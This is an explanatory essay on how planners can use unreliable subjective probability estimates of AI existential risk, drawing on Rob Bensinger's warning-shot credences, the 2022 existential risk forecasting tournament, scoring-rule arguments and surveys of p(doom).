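# Using uncertain probability estimates to decide where attention and planning effort should go

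## The decision problem and an example

People who work on existential risk plan around events that have never happened. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Its permanence separates it from an ordinary disaster. Since no one can count past cases, researchers in this field often publish probabilities that rest on judgement alone, and many add that the figures are unreliable. Other people then have to use those figures to decide what to work on.

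Suppose a planner has a small staff and must decide how to divide their time over the next year. They could prepare for a public disaster caused by AI by drafting legislation, writing briefings for ministers, and listing experts who would be available that week. They could also explain the dangers to the engineers who build AI systems, which is useful with or without a disaster. The preparations are useful mainly if the disaster happens, happens early enough to matter, and leaves governments willing to listen. The planner can only guess how likely each of these is. Refusing to guess doesn't avoid the problem, because the staff will spend the year on something, and whether any split of their time makes sense depends on those probabilities.

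### Credence, expected value and calibration

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, whether or not it is based on a frequency or model. Someone waiting on a station platform for a friend who tends to run late might give a probability of 0.7 that the friend will make the train, based on what they know about the friend, the traffic and the weather. A second person who knows the friend better could reasonably say 0.4. Credences must still follow the rules of probability, so anyone who gives 0.7 to the friend making the train must give 0.3 to the friend missing it.

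To turn probability estimates into a choice, most planners start with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a parking ticket costs $4, the fine for not having one is $60, and a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that an inspector will come by. Going without a ticket has an expected cost of $6, so the driver should buy one. The $6 is an average, and on any given afternoon a driver without a ticket loses either $60 or nothing. When work is useless unless a disaster happens, its expected value is proportional to the probability of the disaster, so halving that probability halves the expected value.

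Calibration is the match between a person's credences and how often the events they forecast happen. A commuter who says "80% I'll be home by six" on fifty mornings is well calibrated if they are home by six on about forty of those days. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. If the commuter says 80% once and gets home at seven, we learn little about their judgement, and the same is true of a forecast about an event that can happen only once.

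### Bensinger's comment on AI warning shots

The running example comes from *RobBensinger's Shortform*, Rob Bensinger's thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but his posts give his personal views unless marked otherwise.

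The comment most likely dates from around the middle of 2022. It is part of an exchange that Bensinger began by reposting remarks from "a few months ago", which refer to the invasion of Ukraine as recent. Bensinger also made a similar argument in a comment on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a pseudonymous post of 14 June on the forum LessWrong.

In the reposted remarks, Bensinger was answering someone who had asked whether an AI "warning shot" might happen. Bensinger thought it was a realistic possibility but probably wouldn't come before AI destroyed the world, and that if it did, the reaction would probably be panicky enough to make things worse. Bensinger also complained that many effective altruists seemed to be basing their AI strategy on the hope that something alarming would happen and everyone would suddenly get serious. A reader then asked what exactly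 counted as a warning shot, and how low Bensinger put the chance that one would happen without the world ending within, say, three years.

Bensinger defined a warning shot as an event in which people widely perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. As a loose test, it should be about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so the threshold for deaths alone is around 300. What the public believes about the cause matters more than the actual cause. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry uses a different definition, which covers only global catastrophes that end up reducing existential risk. Under that definition, the harmful warning shots that Bensinger worries about could not exist.

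The figures that followed concern timing and effects. The timing figures are measured back from the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people, "destroys and/or saves the world". The figures for effects apply to a hypothetical case in which, without a warning shot, AGI arrives in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well. Bensinger then adds a warning shot in 2023.

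| What Bensinger was estimating | Credence |
|---|---|
| A warning shot happens at some point | 12% |
| One happens more than six years before the decisive moment | 6% |
| One happens six years or less before it | 10% |
| A warning shot in 2023 has no major effect | 85% |
| It makes the situation a lot worse | 12% |
| It makes the situation a lot better | 3% |

The timing figures are consistent only if there can be more than one warning shot, since 6% for an early one and 10% for a late one add up to 16%, and the total is 12%. The 4-point overlap is then the chance of getting both. If an early one happens, the chance of a late one is 4/6, or about 67%, and if not, it is 6/94, or about 6%. This is a defensible belief, because whatever allows one AI disaster probably allows another, but Bensinger probably didn't have anything so exact in mind.

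The 12% for a harmful effect and the 3% for a helpful one add up to 15%, and 12 is 80% of 15. So if a warning shot did change anything much, Bensinger gave four-to-one odds that the change would be for the worse. The reasons are in the reposted remarks. The strictest rules might well fall on the most careful developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. A disaster could persuade governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. Machine learning researchers might resent the backlash and turn against the whole subject of safety. The more general argument behind these reasons was that a good outcome requires getting many things right at once, while a frightening event at best corrects the level of fear, and a large random change to a complicated system does more harm than good.

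Bensinger could imagine a warning shot helping if it were a huge accident involving a narrow AI system (one built for a limited task) about twenty to forty years before AGI. It would make it respectable for serious technical people to discuss worse possibilities, and might slow development by five years. That delay would be valuable, since Bensinger also guessed that in a fairly hopeful world with a 10% chance of success, ten extra years before AGI would raise the chance to about 20%. But Bensinger did not expect anything like this to happen, partly because AGI might be less than twenty years away.

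Others reached different conclusions on the same question. lc expected that if a company clearly caused a disaster, AI would face the sort of regulation that had stifled nuclear power in the United States, with politicians competing to condemn the company and a new oversight body modelled on the one for medicines. Bensinger objected that the post's title was too confident, and thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would shorten the time left.

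The table records what one person thought in about 2022, and it should not be read as a current forecast or as MIRI's position. No event of that size happened in 2023, so the 85% can't be checked. The question remains open. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a later book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "Maybe" and says that anyone who wants to make use of one must prepare now. Its emphasis is noticeably different from Bensinger's. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which also starts from the view that building superintelligence would kill everyone, discusses the likelihood of a successful warning shot at greater length.

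### What Bensinger concluded

Readers can easily run together the conclusions in the comment, and they need different kinds of support.

Before giving any figures, Bensinger said, "I don't have stable or reliable probabilities here," and predicted that other people at MIRI would give totally different ones.

Further down the thread, Bensinger again called the numbers low-confidence and unstable, and was reluctant to depend on any plan that assumes either that there will be warning shots or that there won't be. This reluctance makes sense even if the 12% is inaccurate, as long as the true probability isn't close enough to 0 or 1 for a planner to rely on either outcome.

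Bensinger recommended that effective altruists mostly set warning shots aside and think more about things they might be able to cause, especially things that change the culture of machine learning or give technical people a lot of information. One example was a new podcast with excellent discussion of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. If it became very popular among machine-learning researchers, their everyday conversations about catastrophe might become more serious and better informed. Bensinger admitted that such big cultural shifts are rare. Warning shots still deserved some thought, partly because the probabilities were so unreliable.

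### Doubt about an event and doubt about an estimate

It isn't obvious what it means to call a probability unreliable. A 12% chance already expresses doubt, so what is the further doubt about?

A laboratory has tested one coin thoroughly and found it fair. Another coin, found in a magician's house, has never been examined. For someone with no idea which way the magician's coin might lean, the credence that the next toss lands heads is 0.5 for either coin. If each coin then lands heads in nine of ten tosses, the credence for the tested coin stays at 0.5, since the result is a roughly one-in-a-hundred fluke. The credence for the magician's coin should rise sharply. If every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start, the new credence is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which here is 10/12, or about 0.83.

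The next toss was equally uncertain for both coins, but the estimates differed in resilience, the usual word for how little a person should expect a probability to change after further thought or evidence. Only the 0.5 for the tested coin is resilient. Bensinger's 12%, like the 0.5 for the magician's coin, is a low-confidence estimate, meaning a probability whose author expects it to change a good deal with more thought or evidence.

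You can expect an estimate to change without knowing in which direction. A single toss of the magician's coin will shift the credence to 2/3 if it lands heads and to 1/3 if it lands tails, and the average of these is the 1/2 it started from. Likewise, if Bensinger had expected another month's reflection to raise the 12% to 20% on average, he should have written 20% straight away. Hearing that the 12% is unreliable therefore gives a reader no reason to think that the real risk is higher, or that it is lower.

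Resilience makes no difference to someone who has to place a single bet today, and the two coins are worth the same to them. It matters when the bettor can gather evidence first. Anyone allowed one free toss of the magician's coin before betting on the next toss should bet on whichever side came up, and will win two times in three on average. A free toss of the tested coin gives no advantage. Planners can usually gather evidence too. Over a year, they can collect it in March and change course in June, so a 12% estimate that may move to 3% or 40% calls for a different plan from one that will stay at 12%.

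A person can also hold some beliefs about a subject more firmly than others. In a comment on lc's post, Bensinger was unsure whether a warning shot would lengthen or shorten the time left before AGI, but "more confident" that it wouldn't suddenly turn a civilisation that was massively failing at the problem into one that handled it reasonably well. "More confident" might mean a higher credence or a more resilient one, and like most people, Bensinger didn't specify which.

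### Disowned numbers and advice about attention

Bensinger disowned the numbers in the comment but still told people where to put their attention, apparently partly because of those numbers. Multiplying the 12% chance that a warning shot happens by the 3% chance that it makes things a lot better gives 0.36%, or about one in 280. Even this may be too high, because the 3% was for a warning shot twenty-seven years ahead of AGI, and Bensinger thought early ones had the best prospects of helping. A planner who took one in 280 at face value would spend very little of the year on disaster briefings. But any errors in the two original figures carry over into the product, and Bensinger vouched for neither figure.

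Even if the four-to-one odds of harm are right, they don't determine whether a warning shot is good or bad news in expectation, because they leave out the size of the gain and the loss. In Bensinger's imagined case, the chance of things going well starts at 1%, so a warning shot can't lower it by more than one percentage point. A 12% chance of losing that whole point is an expected loss of 0.12 points. A 3% chance of a gain cancels this out if the gain is 4 points, which would raise the chance of success from 1% to 5%. Bensinger never said how much better "a lot better" was. With the same odds, a warning shot is bad news in expectation if the phrase means a 3% chance of success, and good news if it means 10%.

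Some of the advice doesn't depend on the probability estimates. People can record a podcast, but they can only wait for an accident (Bensinger strongly advised against trying to cause one). A planner who rejects all six estimates could therefore still make the podcast. Another could accept them and still spend the year on disaster briefings, believing that good preparation would raise the 3%.

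## Judging how much weight an estimate can bear

Readers can't tell from a figure like Bensinger's 12% alone whether it came from ten years of data or ten seconds of thought. Someone who has to act on it can check five things: whether there is a class of similar past events, whether anyone has tested the model that produced the estimate, whether the forecaster has done well on similar questions, whether informed people reached similar answers independently, and whether they would give the same answers if the question were worded differently. Good past data or a tested model can be enough to support an estimate. Existential risk usually offers neither, so estimates of it depend heavily on the other three.

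### Past events and tested models

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a new one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely the past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. An estimate for a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. For a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, an analyst would have to choose among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution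 and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these is much help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases. This works for asteroid impacts because the whole system is physical. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

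Extrapolation is much less reliable when people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years. Deaths per attack follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extrapolation covers a further ten-millionfold range. If the frequency of attacks fell very slightly faster over that further range, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

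Researchers can also disagree when they use the same model. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of disaster. It discusses two teams that estimated the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

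Probability estimates for extinction through AI have no reference class and no tested model behind them. Warning shots are a slightly easier case, because industrial accidents and terrorist attacks have killed hundreds of people often enough that planners can look up how governments reacted.

### Track records and the tournament of 2022

A forecaster with no comparable cases and no model can still point to past success, which is a good argument for trusting their forecasts on near-term political questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) draws on competitions about events a few weeks to several months away, in which the Good Judgment Project identified highly skilled forecasters and called them superforecasters. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the EA Forum, cites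 a literature review in which Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on this question.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks. Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages of deliberation, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they scored the long-range questions by how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

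Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median answers on AI. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
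| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and it comes from only 29 people. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Four months of argument hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence like ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Some participants had a more practical explanation. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for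 feedback from teammates, mostly anonymous usernames, and having forgotten the question by the time it came.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

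The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. People's accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with how much existential risk they expected by 2100.

The usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% is that they have the better record, and near-equal accuracy weakens that reason. Their failure to foresee so much AI progress doesn't directly show that they underestimated the danger as well. Their misses on the AI questions probably also reflect one underlying surprise, which makes those misses weaker evidence than their number suggests. But in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives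 by 2070. Someone who holds those views and then learns that AI is advancing faster than expected should increase their estimate.

The results of 2025 didn't surprise everyone, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a different set of forecasts, whose median for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. Short-range forecasts of AI can be good, and people can check them within a year.

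The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel for forecasts of this sort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's views have moved slowly. Over nine months, experts raised their expected rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. These views look fairly resilient, though they may have changed little because the forecasters are stubborn.

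Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts the panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The same experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They thought that if this event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The event could fall well short of Bensinger's warning shot, which needs around 300 deaths and a shocked public, but the forecasters will be able to check their estimate fairly soon.

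### How many forecasts it takes to spot a bad forecaster

Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, and the first has a better forecasting record on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because forecasting scores barely change when someone habitually overestimates the probability of rare events.

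They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a long list of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they generously assume that both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is the better forecaster by construction. They then ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

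The logarithmic score gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Someone who says 80% scores about −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and only slightly on those. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, while luck moves each score by around 0.5. Luck's effect on an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N, so detecting F's advantage requires N on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Including constant factors raises this to about two billion. With the Brier score, which measures squared error, the order is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

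The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so that one of them may simply have better luck. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. We can then subtract G's score from F's for each event, and for 99% of events the difference is exactly zero. F's average advantage is still ε²/4, but the standard deviation of the difference is only about ε/2, or 0.005. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the number of events required is

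N ≈ (1.645 × (ε/2) ÷ (ε²/4))² = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

The bell curve gives only a rough answer here, because only about five of the events that separate F from G would happen in a list of that length. The exact answer is somewhat higher. Comparing the forecasters pair by pair has reduced the number of events required from on the order of a hundred million to on the order of a hundred thousand, but the institute had 38.

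Most of those 108,000 questions are wasted on events about which F and G agree. A list containing only events with true probabilities below 1% could be about a hundredth as long. Larger errors are even easier to detect. A person who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, an outcome to which the person's own estimates give a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks "empirically undetectable", since a few hundred well-chosen questions could reveal it. The institute is also working on ways to improve low-probability forecasts. But the questions would have to be about things like freak accidents and bank failures, and a good score on those may be little evidence of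 accuracy about AI.

### Why estimates differ, and when agreement counts

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected some well-known people's estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, had said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, put it at 10% to 20% and said that anyone giving such a number was "just making a wild guess".

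Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humans losing control of society. Estimates also depend on timing. Among tournament participants who answered the later survey, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. Assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 6% and 1%. When the deadline for extinction was also moved back to 2200, they were 7% and 3%. The gap had shrunk to a little over twofold, which suggests that the two groups disagree a good deal about timing. This is weak evidence, because the samples were small and the definition of extinction had changed slightly.

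People who know little about a question also give different estimates from one another. titotal compares estimating extinction risk with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows almost nothing about Tanzania still knows that it has more people than the Vatican and fewer than about a billion, which limits the error. Nothing similar limits a guess about extinction. In another example, a man called Ed doesn't know how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next fifty years. He says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to claim 99% confidence that there won't be one. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, hundreds of times lower.

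Breaking the question into steps can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the later ones. Arguments about AI risk often have several steps like this. A later study that paired concerned and sceptical forecasters found that differences in general outlook also matter.

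Wide disagreement is a reason to put little weight on any one figure. Does close agreement justify more weight? For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

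Nearly all the models answered about 10%, but this is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the problem separately. The models learned from much of the same writing, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive, and Kauk leaves open whether this reflects any real understanding of what AI can do.

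A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the benefit of averaging forecasts. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. For 241 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Human forecasters have the same problem to a lesser degree. The tournament's medians did well on the resolved questions because individual errors partly cancelled out. Taking the median would not remove a bias shared by the whole group, and nobody can check the extinction forecasts for one. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and existential risk is a frequent topic in that movement. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's offhand 5% can become the moderate position once enough people defer to it.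 When a planner hears the same figure from five colleagues, it helps to check whether they all got it from the same source.

### Changing the wording or the audience

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

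If mentioning lightning changes people's estimates by a factor of 600,000, the change doesn't reflect a new opinion about the world. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a number already in view pulls a person's guess toward it. Percentages suggest values between 1 and 99, while odds suggest the very small chances found in lotteries. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but a commenter replied that an effect this big could shrink a thousandfold and still matter.

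Experts' answers also shift with the wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant received one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction caused by any future AI advances and 10% for extinction caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between the groups' medians rather than within any one person's answers.

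Sometimes a report misstates the question that respondents were asked. An early version of the institute's paper on its expert panel said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected the text, but nobody can tell which question the respondents had in mind.

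The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, then spoke with Greg Kestin, a physicist there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% before the event to 70% after it. The AI researchers' median on nearly the same question was 5%.

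The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they were not a random sample, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Kestin and Soares also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which made the question about a more dangerous world. Respondents chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

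Of the fifteen attendees who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found the opposite pattern, with the people least familiar with AI safety also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. In either case, a median estimate depends partly on who was asked.

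### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on many of these weaknesses to argue that governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They start from the principle in political philosophy that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and people who lose by the ban are entitled to reasons.

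The next premise is that only past cases, a theory, or a forecaster's judgement can justify a probability to a sceptic. AI extinction has no reference class and no theory. A forecaster's judgement would need the support of a track record, and nobody can have a relevant one for a unique and improbable event decades away. That leaves only guesses, which differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the guesses are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasts up. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so a forecaster with a range of values in mind will report the high end. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks. A forecaster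 who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should report the average, about 0.5%. That is near the high end, but it is also the right probability to use in a bet or an expected-value calculation, so the score hasn't distorted the forecast.

The final premise is that, with billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance is a case for drastic measures on expected value grounds, including a halt to AI development. Mistaking 0.01% for 1% could therefore change a government's whole policy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

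The first reader to comment on the essay asked whether the uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, a government that treats the risk as negligible is also relying on a number it can't justify, such as 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the quantity they call unknowable. The commenter wanted policies that would still do good if the risk is high, as well as if it is low.

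Discarding an estimate does not remove the need to decide. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) disputes the position of the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who favour extreme precaution against rare disasters and distrust forecasters' estimates of them. It questions whether anyone can justify such precautions without tacit judgements of probability. Declining to take precautions is equally hard to justify without them. A minister who funds pandemic preparation but does nothing about AI has ranked the two risks, even if nobody wrote down a figure. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes a more modest case for forecasting, that forecasters are useful when they revise short-range forecasts quickly and so guide small changes of policy.

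Some critics reject probabilities for unique events altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They object that these particular forecasts are bad, but accept that this could change in theory. In an older post, Alexander argued that a made-up number is often better than none, since even a rough guess at Tanzania's population rules out a trillion. titotal accepts this but adds that a made-up number will probably be poor, so people should keep track of which conclusions depend on it.

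Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument only to public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A planner with a small staff restricts nobody's freedom by spending April on draft legislation, so the planner can reasonably act on a guess. But if a draft with "12%" on its first page goes to a minister, the minister will have to defend that figure to people who stand to lose from the law.

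## Stating an estimate so that others can use it

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan. Among themselves they put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written advice gave it "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the officer who wrote those words expected people to read them as "not too good". Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable.

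A number would have prevented this misunderstanding, but a number alone can cause others. An author can prevent most of them by specifying the event and its deadline, giving a best guess, saying how much that guess might change and why, recording the evidence, and checking that the figure is consistent with related ones.

### Fixing the event and the deadline

Forecasting tournaments word their questions so that a judge can say afterwards whether the event happened. Bensinger's definition of a warning shot is looser, as he said. After an AI disaster, people could count the deaths, but they might never agree on whether it was a tenth as shocking as the attacks of 11 September, or on how many people must blame AI for the blame to be "wide".

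The deadline is a bigger problem because Bensinger counts back from the moment when AGI destroys or saves the world. People who lived through a warning shot in 2028 couldn't tell whether it was an early one (6%) or a late one (10%). The reader who prompted the figures had also asked about a gap of three years, but Bensinger divided the time at six, so we only know that the answer is between 6% and 12%.

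The name of an event can also be ambiguous. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. MichaelA's forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five scenarios that this phrase might cover, including an AI that pursues its own goals, an AI that tries to obey but makes a catastrophic mistake, and an AI that faithfully obeys a malicious owner. If Ord meant only the first, the total risk from AI could be well above 1 in 10. Someone choosing between work on how AI systems behave and work on who controls them would need to know which scenarios the estimate covers.

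### Whether to give a number at all

Some people think that an author with no data should describe the danger in words, without giving a probability. Yudkowsky, in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), advised against making up probabilities without a decent basis. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. Calling a gut feeling "one in a thousand" doesn't mean that events that produce that feeling happen one time in a thousand.

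Yudkowsky's example was an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to start up near Geneva. A speaker had given at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing it to be safe were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which was an expected loss of several thousand lives when nearly seven billion people were alive. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the argument that the papers might be wrong, but he objected to the air of authority that the numbers gave it. He preferred to ask what would happen if people banned every physics experiment whose safety they couldn't be absolutely sure of.

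Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, defends invented numbers with a problem from medicine. About 1% of the women who have a certain breast scan have cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

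Most doctors guess around 80%. Suppose a doctor knows how well the scan works but has forgotten how common the cancer is, and guesses 3%, which is three times the true rate. The same formula then gives about 20%, which is wrong but much closer to the truth than 80%. Alexander recommends crude models like this as a second opinion, because they lack common sense but are free of the biases of human intuition.

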